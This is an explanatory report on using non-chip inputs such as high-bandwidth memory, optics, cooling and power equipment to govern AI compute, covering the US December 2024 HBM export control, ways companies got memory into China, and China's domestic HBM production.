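# Memory, Optics, Cooling and Power Equipment as Levers for Governing AI Compute

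## What an AI data center needs besides processors

Compute governance means regulating artificial intelligence through the computing hardware it runs on. So far governments have applied it mainly to AI chips, which are processors built for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Huawei Ascend chips. In the best-known case, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules.

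AI chips need memory beside them, fast links to one another, electricity at a voltage they can use, and equipment to remove their heat. A government, or the parties to a treaty, might also use these other parts to control or monitor AI. "Non-chip" is a loose label for them, because memory and optical modules also contain chips.

### One data center, from the grid to the chip

Microsoft is building one of the largest AI data centers, Fairwater, in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. The campus covers 315 acres, and its design links hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GPUs into one machine, according to Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter*. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that on completion in 2028 the campus's computing equipment should be able to draw about 2,263 megawatts, nearly three times the average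 demand of the city of San Diego.

ATC, a utility that builds many of Wisconsin's power lines, is running two high-voltage (345-kilovolt) lines, each with two circuits, into an industrial zone in Mount Pleasant. It is also adding lines between new and existing substations there. ATC's *Western Feed Transmission Line Project* puts the total cost at about $625 million. Three approved transmission projects for Microsoft's campus and a Meta data center elsewhere in the state will cost at least $1.18 billion, according to WisBusiness' *Data center critics alarmed by ATC’s plans*.

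A substation has transformers that lower the voltage, circuit breakers that cut off a line when a fault occurs, switchgear that directs the current, and meters that record how much passes. At Fairwater, 120 miles of underground medium-voltage cable then carry the power across the campus, where more transformers lower its voltage again before it reaches the computers.

Inside a data center, a distribution unit divides the power between the computers, the cooling system and everything else. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) explains that batteries usually cover the first few minutes of a power cut, and diesel generators then take over. At a second Fairwater site, in Atlanta, Microsoft relies on a dependable grid connection instead and gives the GPUs no such backup, according to its *Infinite scale* (2025). Anyone searching for AI data centers by their rows of generators could miss such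 a site.

The power goes to racks, which are cabinets of servers. A Fairwater rack holds up to 72 GPUs and draws about 140 kilowatts, roughly as much as 140 American households. Each GPU shares a package with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies, because ordinary memory delivers data too slowly to keep a modern AI chip busy. Manufacturers add the HBM during packaging, before the finished chip is sold, so a shortage of HBM affects AI chip companies first and data center builders only later.

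The GPUs constantly exchange results while they train a model. Within a rack, they use NVLink, Nvidia's own short-range connection. Between racks, the network gives each GPU 800 gigabits per second. At such speeds an electrical signal fades within a few meters, so longer links use optical fiber, with a transceiver at each end to convert between electrical signals and light. Microsoft put the racks on two floors to shorten the distances between them. A separate optical network connects the Fairwater sites so that a training job can span more than one campus. Microsoft added more than 120,000 miles of fiber across the United States in one year for this network.

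Nearly all of the electricity turns into heat. Pilz and Heim estimate that cooling takes between 10 and 30 percent of a data center's electricity. At Fairwater, pipes carry cold liquid into the servers, and the hot water flows out to cooling fins along the sides of the building, where 172 20-foot fans help chill it before it returns. The water circulates in a closed loop. In Atlanta, the first fill equals what 20 homes use in a year, and Microsoft expects it to last at least six years, so an observer would learn little about the site from its water bills. The fans stand in the open, however, and a satellite can photograph them.

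### Converting chips into megawatts

Because old and new processors differ in computing capacity, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI calculates a chip's value by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 scores about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

As a rule of thumb, 10,000 H100-equivalents draw roughly 10 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses this figure to compare facilities of different sizes. The rule is based on Nvidia's specifications, under which a server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. That is about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, or nearly 13 megawatts for 10,000 chips before any cooling.

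Real sites fall both above and below the rule of 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis, has about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents and about 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, or 6.4 megawatts per 10,000. The figure for Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, is 12.7 megawatts. Neither figure includes cooling and other overheads, for which Epoch AI normally adds 20 to 40 percent. Ten megawatts is a fair middle value, but it will become too high as chips grow more efficient. A building that escapes notice because it draws less than 10 megawatts will be able to hold more computing power with each generation of chips.

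### Why governance began with AI chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for starting with chips. It compares computing power ("compute") with the other inputs to an AI model, which are data, algorithms and human talent, and identifies four properties that suit compute to regulation.

Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips in a large data center, which is hard to overlook. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and its operator needs permits and a grid connection. Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, for example by unplugging it. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed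 to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

Compute is also quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, whereas a list of researchers gives only a poor idea of what they can build. The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan's TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and Nvidia held more than 90 percent of the market for data center GPUs. Sastry and colleagues rated compute "high" on all four properties and gave no other input a "high" on any of them.

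A single GPU is easy to carry and hide, but detecting a large number of them depends mostly on the power supply, the cooling plant and the size of the building. Sastry and colleagues also suggest using networking, cooling and energy infrastructure to estimate how much computing power someone has. They concede that an operator might put a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, though they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way.

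The advantages of compute for governing AI may not last. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, accept the four properties but warn that better algorithms could reduce the number of chips a dangerous system needs. Countries could also build their own chip industries, which would spread out a supply chain that now runs through a few firms.

### What chip controls leave open

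An export control works at the moment of sale or shipment. It has much less effect on a chip that a middleman diverts afterwards, and none on a chip sold before the rule existed.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent servers on to China. Courts have yet to rule on most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. The rest of the estimate depends heavily on the unknown amount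 of smuggling that goes undetected.

Trade statistics also support this. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Chips sold legally pose a different problem, because regulators may not know who has them. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's 2026 figures, report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to an owning company. They write "chips", but Epoch AI's notes show that the figures are in H100-equivalents. Five of these companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner, 1.12 million went to buyers in China and 3.36 million to a mixed group labeled "other".

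Few of these owners are likely to be hiding. The "other" group includes smaller cloud companies, national AI projects, ordinary businesses and research laboratories. One of the cloud companies, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active data centers, according to Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research would reduce the unexplained remainder to about a million, and they treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

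That limit is uncertain. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" group. This had inflated the group by around a million H100-equivalents, an error as large as the proposed limit. Smuggled chips add to the uncertainty. Epoch AI leaves them out of its main figure for China, so they must be counted elsewhere in the totals, perhaps under the company that first bought them.

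Knowing who owns AI chips also does not show where they are. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of global AI computing power. It did not locate the other 56 percent, even where the owner was a well-known company. Non-chip components may help locate the rest, because a smuggled or untraced chip needs the same electricity and cooling as any other.

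### Three jobs and three tests

Controls on hardware can serve three purposes. Denial keeps computing power from someone, as an export ban tries to do. Counting establishes how much computing power exists and where it is. The third purpose, use verification, is to establish what a data center is doing with its chips, for example whether it is training a model that a treaty forbids. A component may suit one purpose and be useless for another. An electricity meter can't deny anyone computing power, but its readings could help a regulator notice that a supposed warehouse draws 30 megawatts day and night, as a data center might.

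Three tests are useful for judging whether a component can help govern AI compute. Supplier concentration is how few firms or countries make the component, and so how few must cooperate for a control to work. Substitutability is how well, how fast and at what cost a buyer can do without it. Difficulty of evasion is how hard it is to get around the control by smuggling, false paperwork or concealment.

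Suppose a single factory made every quick-release coupling for the pipes in liquid-cooled servers. The coupling would meet the test of supplier concentration, since one government could stop all shipments. But if any good machine shop could make a slightly leakier copy within a month, the coupling would fail the test of substitutability, and a ban would delay the buyer by a month and add some maintenance.

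How much each test matters depends on the job. A component used for denial has to pass all three, because one willing supplier, one adequate replacement or one smuggling route can defeat denial. A component with many suppliers can still work for counting if every large site needs it and buying or installing it leaves a trace. Use verification depends mainly on whether the operator can falsify the measurement.

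### Three problems for any agreement

No single component could enforce an international agreement on AI. Koopmanschap and Barten set out what a complete system would have to do. They assume a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which someone could break the agreement, and they require that all capacity above it be under supervision. This gives them three sub-problems:

- **Preventing escape from monitoring:** a data center that inspectors already know about must not break the rules.
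- **Preventing uncontrolled acquisition:** every new AI chip must go to a monitored facility.
- **Detecting hidden capacity:** inspectors must find the chips that already exist elsewhere, including those in undeclared data centers, meaning facilities hidden from the authority or treaty partner that is supposed to know of them.

The sub-problems depend on one another. If no new chips can leak out, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. If that search fails, inspectors monitor only the computing power that members declared.

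Koopmanschap and Barten consider escape and acquisition manageable. Inspectors can watch a known site continuously and, as a last resort, have its power cut from a single point. New chips pass through so few factories that governments could track them or halt production. They are more worried about hidden capacity, because a small data center looks like an ordinary commercial building and uses a similar amount of power, and satellites reliably find only facilities above about 10 megawatts. Yet the eight sets of proposals for international agreements that they compared focused most on preventing escape. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, and commercial secrecy or a refusal to admit inspectors could defeat a measure well before it reaches its technical limits.

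Non-chip components bear on all three sub-problems.

| Component | Most likely job | Sub-problem | How it might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | Denial | Acquisition | Chipmakers need it to finish competitive AI chips |
| Optical transceivers and network links | Use verification; possibly denial | Escape; possibly acquisition | Inspectors could limit or measure traffic between chips |
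| Cooling equipment | Counting | Hidden capacity | Large units stand outdoors, and their size indicates the heat load |
| Transformers and substation equipment | Counting | Hidden capacity | Orders and shipments may leave records before a site opens |
| Electricity supply and meters | Counting; use verification | Hidden capacity; escape | Demand can reveal a site, and changes in it may reflect the work its chips do |

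Of these inputs, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the strongest candidate for denying access to AI compute. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM good enough for leading AI chips, and the United States already restricts its export. Epoch AI identifies limited HBM supply as the main constraint on Huawei's AI chip output, and expects the company to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

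Cooling and power equipment is far less specific to AI. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters and hospitals also buy transformers and chillers, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that a steady 10-megawatt load does not by itself identify an AI data center. Cutting off the supply would harm many buyers outside AI. Using the equipment to find data centers avoids that harm, but someone still has to establish what is inside the building.

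## The US export control on high-bandwidth memory

Under the chip controls of 2022 and 2023, Chinese companies could still buy high-bandwidth memory in large volumes and mount it beside processors they designed. In December 2024, BIS extended the controls to the memory.

### How HBM works

An HBM stack consists of memory dies on top of a logic die that communicates with the processor. The memory is dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the same basic kind that ordinary computers use. Tiny vertical connections through the dies, called through-silicon vias, link them. During packaging, a manufacturer mounts several stacks and a processor side by side on a piece of silicon called an interposer.

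Ordinary DRAM sits on separate chips and reaches the processor through relatively narrow channels on the motherboard. A stack of high-bandwidth memory right beside the processor can use many more channels at once, so it delivers far more data and draws less power (Grunewald and Akula, *High-Bandwidth Memory*, 2026).

Processor speeds have grown faster than memory speeds for decades. In 1994 the computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee called the resulting limit the "memory wall". As a simplified example, suppose a language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, fill 70 gigabytes, and a chip must read all of them to produce each new word. Memory that delivers 3.5 terabytes per second, about as fast as an H100's, needs 20 milliseconds to supply them. The arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on a processor that performs 2,000 trillion operations per second,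 so the processor is idle for almost all of the 20 milliseconds.

Operators reduce the waste by answering many users at once, so the processor does more work with each weight it reads. Even so, with memory a tenth as fast, each pass through the weights would take 200 milliseconds, and every user would wait ten times as long for each word.

SK Hynix, working with the US chip designer AMD, produced the first HBM chip in 2013. Every major AI chip company, including Huawei, now uses HBM, and it is the most expensive part of an AI chip. Wang's *Export Controls and HBM* puts it at half the total cost of an Nvidia H100. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 percent of component spending on Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon AI chips in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025. The logic dies, which do the computing, accounted for only 13 or 14 percent.

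### Three suppliers in two countries

SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States control 97 percent of HBM wafer production, according to Grunewald and Akula. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix took 50 percent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, as EconoTimes reports in *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). The shares total 101 percent because of rounding.

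The ranking can change quickly. SK Hynix led Samsung by 37 percentage points in the first quarter and by 17 in the second. The investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung moved ahead in the third quarter, with HBM sales of $8.7 billion to SK Hynix's $7.6 billion (Kwon 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). The ranking matters less for export controls than where the suppliers are located. About five-sixths of the revenue goes to companies in South Korea, so a US control that covered only US-made memory would not apply to most of the supply.

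### What the December 2024 rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule on December 2, 2024, and gave exporters until December 31 to comply with the HBM provisions. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS said it aimed to slow China's efforts to produce its own advanced AI chips, which relied on imported HBM.

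**Classification.** The rule adds HBM to the US list of controlled goods as entry 3A090.c, alongside the existing entries for advanced AI chips, 3A090.a and 3A090.b. The new entry covers any memory with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, whether or not it follows the industry's HBM standard. BIS stated that every HBM stack then in production exceeded this level. It chose density over plain bandwidth because chip designers could otherwise easily avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks.

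Exporters need a license to send 3A090.c memory to Macau or to any country in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. They also need one to sell it anywhere to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those places. Huawei therefore cannot avoid the rule by buying through a subsidiary in Vietnam, as the Washington think tank CSIS points out in *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. BIS presumes it will refuse these licenses, but presumes it will approve them when the recipient is in China and belongs to a company based outside the restricted countries.

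The United States uses foreign direct product rules to claim authority over some goods made abroad with US technology, software or tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied one of these rules to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Samsung and SK Hynix make all their chips with US equipment, so their HBM falls under the control even if it never enters the United States.

Entry 3A090.c covers HBM that a company ships as a separate product. It no longer applies once a packager has joined the HBM to a processor, provided that processing is the main function of the combined product. BIS then judges the whole chip by its processing performance under 3A090.a or 3A090.b. A logic die that serves only as the memory's interface does not change the classification, so the standard base die in an HBM stack does not exempt the stack from 3A090.c.

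The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* allows some older memory to go to China without an individual license. The memory's bandwidth density must be below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, and the exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries. The company that designed the finished chip must buy the memory directly, and the exporter must ship it to the packaging site without going through a distributor. The finished chip must generally stay below the performance limits for AI chips.

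If the packaging company is from the United States or an approved country, it confirms in writing that it has packaged the memory and sent it to the designer. Any other packager must return the finished chips to the exporter, who counts the stacks inside and compares the total with the number shipped. If the two numbers differ by more than 1 percent, the exporter must stop doing business with that designer and packager until it resolves the discrepancy. If it cannot, it must report the discrepancy to BIS within 60 days of finding it.

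Under the rule, the country-wide control begins at 2, and 3.3 is the upper limit for the exception. CSIS and The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* instead give 3.3 as the level at which the control begins. Officials told CSIS that they intended to let China keep buying HBM2, a generation from 2016, under strict checks on its use and users.

### The formula applied to HBM4

Memory bandwidth density is the bandwidth of a stack or package divided by its area:

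*density = bandwidth (GB/s) ÷ area (mm²)*

Samsung began shipping HBM4 in volume in February 2026. Under the industry standard, an HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections, each carrying 8 gigabits per second. Together they carry 16,384 gigabits, or 2,048 gigabytes, per second.

The rule lists no areas for particular products. Assume that the stack measures 11 by 13 millimeters, or 143 square millimeters:

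*2,048 ÷ 143 = 14.3 GB/s per mm²*

That is about seven times the control threshold and more than four times the ceiling for the exception. The stack would have to cover 1,024 square millimeters to fall to the threshold, so an error of a few millimeters in the assumed size would not change whether it is controlled.

Older high-bandwidth memory is much closer to the threshold. An early HBM2 stack with a bandwidth of 256 gigabytes per second and an area of about 92 square millimeters has a bandwidth density of about 2.8 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. It needs a license but can qualify for the exception, as the officials intended. HBM2E, the faster version that followed, exceeds the exception's density limit.

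### How memory still reached China

Chinese companies stockpiled HBM during the nine months in which Washington signaled that it would restrict it. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the most detailed estimate of the stockpile and calls HBM the bottleneck in Huawei's chip production. According to The Decoder's account of the analysis, China accumulated 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them from Samsung. Samsung reportedly shipped 7 million of these in the month between the announcement of the rule and the start of the restrictions.

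Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million chips. The 7 million stacks bought in the last month alone would be enough for 875,000. Grunewald and Akula value those 7 million stacks at more than $1 billion, or at least $140 each.

These numbers are estimates, and they probably all come from SemiAnalysis. Grunewald and Akula give the same total of 13 million but attribute all of it to Samsung. Other evidence supports the general picture that Chinese companies were buying much more HBM than they used. Wang reports that Chinese AI chips used only about 1 percent of the world's HBM in 2024, while China provided 20 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue. Without stockpiling, both figures could be true only if Samsung had about 5 percent of the world market, and its share was far larger.

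The second piece of evidence is a teardown of an Ascend 910C, in which the analysis firm TechInsights found HBM2E from both Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. Both companies say they stopped selling to Huawei after the US controls of 2020. If so, the memory reached Huawei through other buyers. A teardown can show who made the memory, but not when it was sold or how many more stacks Huawei has.

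Buying before the deadline did not break the new rule, and BIS could have prevented much of it by making the control effective immediately. SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025.

**Memory inside permitted chips.** A second route around the control used the exemption for finished chips. SemiAnalysis reported that in late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies attached Samsung HBM to very simple processors that stayed below the performance limits, and it named the companies it believed were involved. The processors had little value, and the packages were a way to get the memory across the border.

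According to Grunewald and Akula, the companies attached the memory so loosely that the buyers could easily remove it in China and use it in other chips. Memory is harder to recover from ordinary AI chips, because their makers have no reason to make it removable.

Both claims rest on industry analysis and trade reporting, which are weaker evidence than the indictments behind many estimates of smuggled GPUs. SemiAnalysis concluded that the practice had stopped when the companies' revenues returned to normal, but their revenues would also have dropped if the trade had moved to other firms. It is also unclear whether the exemption ever covered such products. It applies only if processing is the main function, which is hard to argue for a package whose value lies almost entirely in its memory.

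HBM stacks are also small and light, and a smuggler needs to bring in only eight to supply the most expensive part of an AI chip. Even so, the control seems to have had an effect. Huawei is short of HBM, and The Decoder reports that in trade talks Beijing asked for relief from controls on HBM rather than on lithography machines or access to TSMC.

### Gaps in the controls on equipment

A ban on finished memory gives China a reason to make its own, so the December 2024 rule also restricted some of the equipment needed to make it. The rule covers machines that etch the holes for through-silicon vias, if the holes are at least ten times as deep as they are wide and the machine works quickly and evenly enough for mass production. It also covers machines that later thin the wafer to expose those connections.

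Grunewald and Akula argue that important tools remain available. The rule doesn't cover equipment for hybrid bonding, a way of joining dies that makes stacks thinner and that future generations of HBM will probably need. They also suggest controls on tools that measure the alignment of the layers and on plasma tools that cut dies from a wafer.

Other gaps come from agreements with allies. Under the rule, the US claims authority over any foreign chipmaking machine that contains even one chip made with US technology, which is nearly every machine. BIS exempted Japan, the Netherlands and other countries with similar controls. Japanese and Dutch companies can still sell China some older lithography machines. Chinese manufacturers can use these to make finer circuits by exposing a wafer several times, though this slows production and causes more defects. Grunewald and Akula want the Dutch government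 to stop ASML from servicing machines already in China.

Parts and subcomponents are harder to control than complete machines because many also have ordinary uses. The rule requires licenses for goods that will help Chinese companies build certain chipmaking tools, but this requirement depends on the seller knowing the buyer's plans. Industry sources told CSIS that Chinese chipmakers had obtained US equipment and components through shell companies and partner firms.

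The best-known omission is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading DRAM manufacturer, which is not on the Entity List. Listing it would require its US suppliers to obtain licenses that BIS seldom grants. Grunewald and Akula attribute CXMT's absence largely to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, an equipment maker that earns 45 percent of its revenue in China. They cite an analysis concluding that CXMT has probably stockpiled enough equipment to produce HBM through 2026 or 2027, so adding it to the list now would have a delayed effect.

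### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) strengthened the rules by presuming that any advanced processor leaving a chip factory or packaging plant is a restricted AI chip, unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. One way to show this is to have a trusted packager certify that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion for exports from 2029 onward. The bureau thus treats HBM as a sign that a chip is meant for AI.

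The same rule widened the definition of advanced DRAM. BIS had found that its technical limits, which came from a theoretical industry roadmap, missed some memory that was equivalent in practice. The new definition lowers the density threshold from 0.288 to 0.20 gigabits per square millimeter, so restrictions on equipment and services apply to more factories.

Trade negotiations later pushed US policy toward looser controls. In May 2025 BIS was reportedly considering adding CXMT to the Entity List, but it seems to have shelved the idea. In November 2025 it suspended for one year a rule that would have extended Entity List restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed companies. The Trump administration also decided to let China buy Nvidia's H200, which has considerably more memory bandwidth than Chinese chips. This gives Chinese companies the use of advanced HBM, but not the separate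 stacks that Huawei needs.

The latest major rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for AI chips in foreign data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the new control omits 3A090.c. The omission makes sense because memory stacks alone provide no computing time to rent. Another part of the rule may matter more for HBM. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), chip designers in countries that face a license requirement now have fewer ways to show that an advanced processor is not a restricted AI chip. This could make the permitted-chip route harder to use, although a designer could still choose a processor too old to trigger the presumption.

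Enforcement depends heavily on the exporting companies, because BIS has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports. Grunewald and Akula urged Congress to approve a $303 million budget for the agency, a 60 percent increase. They also support paying whistleblowers rewards from the penalties on violators, as a bipartisan Senate bill proposed in 2025.

### The case against tighter controls

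Samsung lost a substantial business because of the control. When the rule came out, Wang expected it to do little harm to SK Hynix and Micron, which sold most of their HBM to Nvidia and other customers outside China.

The loss matters less while demand is this high, because producers can sell the stacks barred from China to other buyers. SK Hynix's quarterly revenue passed 100 trillion won, about $75 billion, for the first time in the third quarter of 2026, and its operating margin was 80 percent (Hsiao, 2026, *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted...*). Bernstein estimates that Samsung's HBM sales grew by 33 percent in the same quarter. If supply overtakes demand, as it often has in the memory business, Korean companies will have a stronger reason to oppose the controls.

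South Korea may also fear Chinese retaliation. CSIS suggests that Seoul might prefer following a US rule to adopting its own equivalent, because China would then have less reason to blame South Korea. Tighter controls would make this position harder to maintain, especially if Washington asked Seoul to inspect shipments or punish South Korean companies.

The second objection is that a ban helps Chinese memory makers. They had neglected HBM, probably because they saw little demand for it, and the rule gives them a guaranteed market. Wang expected Chinese chip designers to switch to domestic memory and the government to increase its support. Within hours of the announcement, Chinese industry associations warned their members that US chips were unreliable.

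This is a real drawback, but it applies more to some controls than to others. A ban on finished HBM pushes customers toward Chinese producers, while a ban on equipment makes it harder for those producers to meet that demand. Controlling HBM with only weak controls on equipment is therefore the worst combination for the United States. Huawei was already supporting domestic HBM before the rule took effect, so lifting the ban would not necessarily end that effort. Wang expects Chinese companies to keep advancing but thinks the controls will force them onto slower and more expensive paths.

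Grunewald and Akula propose limiting export controls by setting thresholds according to what China can produce in large quantities, rather than automatically restricting everything below the best US technology. BIS would then have to revise the HBM threshold as Chinese production improves.

### Counting AI chips by their memory

Having so few suppliers could also help governments count AI chips. If SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron reported every HBM stack they sold, a regulator could estimate how many AI chips the buyers could make, without relying on the buyers' own figures.

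HBM suits this purpose better than the most advanced logic dies. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 percent of the world's HBM by value in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic die production. A large order for HBM is almost certainly for AI chips, whereas a large order for logic dies might be for phones. There are also few contracts to check. SK Hynix has long-term agreements with just 14 major customers.

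Epoch AI already does a similar calculation in the opposite direction. Its model estimates demand for memory by multiplying estimated chip production by the components in each chip and allowing for manufacturing losses. A regulator with sales reports would work back from the memory to the number of chips.

A rough version is already possible with public trade data. Bernstein based its estimate of HBM sales on South Korean export statistics, which are broken down by province and so distinguish exports from where Samsung packages its HBM from exports from where SK Hynix produces it. In September 2026, Malaysia received 22 percent of the exports. But the statistics record only value and weight, not the number of stacks in a shipment, and the finished chip may end up in a different country from the one that receives the memory.

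Some of the paperwork for a better count already exists. Exporters must write 3A090.c on the commercial invoice, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024) gives shipments under the license exception their own code in the export filing system. The exception also requires some exporters to count the stacks they send out and the stacks that are returned. The January 2025 rule introduced quarterly reports from chip factories on the AI chips they make for certain designers, including the model and the quantity sold. BIS could ask memory makers for similar reports.

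Sales figures alone would give an upper limit on the number of chips made. If the three companies shipped 10 million stacks to packagers who put eight in each chip, the packagers could make at most 1.25 million chips. If 30 percent of those chips were defective, the loss rate that Grunewald and Akula assume for Chinese production, 875,000 would work. A narrower estimate would require packagers to report finished chips, damaged stacks and stacks in storage.

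Say they report 1.1 million finished chips, 500,000 damaged stacks and 400,000 in storage. That accounts for 9.7 million stacks. The missing 300,000 would be enough for another 37,500 chips. Inspectors would also need to see the damaged stacks, since a packager could divert working stacks and report them as damaged.

The license exception allows a discrepancy of 1 percent. Out of 10 million stacks, that is 100,000, enough for 12,500 chips. If each chip had the capacity of an H100, together they would draw about 12 megawatts, roughly as much as the smallest data center that satellites can reliably find. A counting system for an international agreement would need a stricter limit or a way to track individual stacks.

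Serial numbers would make high-bandwidth memory easier to trace. The license exception requires a count but not serial numbers. A memory maker could store a unique number in the logic die at the bottom of each stack and record the buyer. The packager would then record which stacks went into which chip. With these records, a laboratory that found Korean memory in a Huawei chip could identify the first buyer as well as the manufacturer, giving investigators a place to start. Finding the same memory number in two chips would reveal a forgery.

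The technical burden of reporting looks modest for the three companies, which already test their products and track them for quality control. Commercial secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because memory orders show how many chips Nvidia or Google plans to make months before the chips go on sale. The companies would therefore want a government to keep the reports confidential. The United States could require reports from Micron, but a reliable count would need South Korea's cooperation. Samsung's reported sales just before the deadline are a reason to have inspectors check the reports against production records.

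Even complete records would measure computing power only approximately. Nvidia's B200 uses eight stacks, like the Ascend 910C, but is much faster, so a regulator would need to know the chip model before converting stacks into H100-equivalents. The records also would not show where a chip went after its first sale unless later owners reported transfers. Companies would need to declare separately any stacks they bought before the system began, and memory from Chinese producers would not be counted unless China joined.

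## China's replacements for foreign high-bandwidth memory

A ban on HBM becomes much less effective once Chinese companies can make enough of their own. CXMT, the memory maker that the US left off the Entity List, has come closest. By late 2026 it was producing HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, but only in small quantities, and most of the output was defective.

### CXMT's progress

CXMT is already a large producer of ordinary memory. It ranked fourth in the world by DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, with a 10 percent share, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (2026) reports that CXMT's three main factories can each process about 100,000 wafers a month and that its revenue for the first nine months of the year was 269 billion yuan.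 HBM takes up only about 9 percent of CXMT's wafer capacity, according to Epoch AI's figures.

In February 2026, Grunewald and Akula wrote in AI Frontiers that CXMT was making second-generation HBM, comparable to what South Korean companies first produced in 2016. Zuhair reported in *China's CXMT Ships Out HBM3 Samples to Huawei* that CXMT had also sent Huawei samples of the later HBM3 and planned to release HBM3E by 2027.

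The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August 2026 that CXMT had begun small-scale production of HBM3E. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* calls this stage "risk production", meaning trial runs before a manufacturer has proved its process. By October CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers, including Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head.

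Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E chips were usable, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3, and one of the people expected CXMT's chips to cost more than foreign equivalents. CXMT still planned to start limited production by the end of the year. The figures come only from these two unnamed people, and CXMT did not comment on them.

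### The memory Huawei sells under its own name

In September 2025 Huawei announced that its next AI chips would use proprietary memory. According to Converge Digest, the Ascend 950PR uses a cheaper type called HiBL 1.0, and the Ascend 950DT uses HiZQ 2.0, with 144 gigabytes of capacity and 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth. Huawei has not disclosed who makes either. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) noted in late November 2026 that Huawei was shipping its own HBM even though no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

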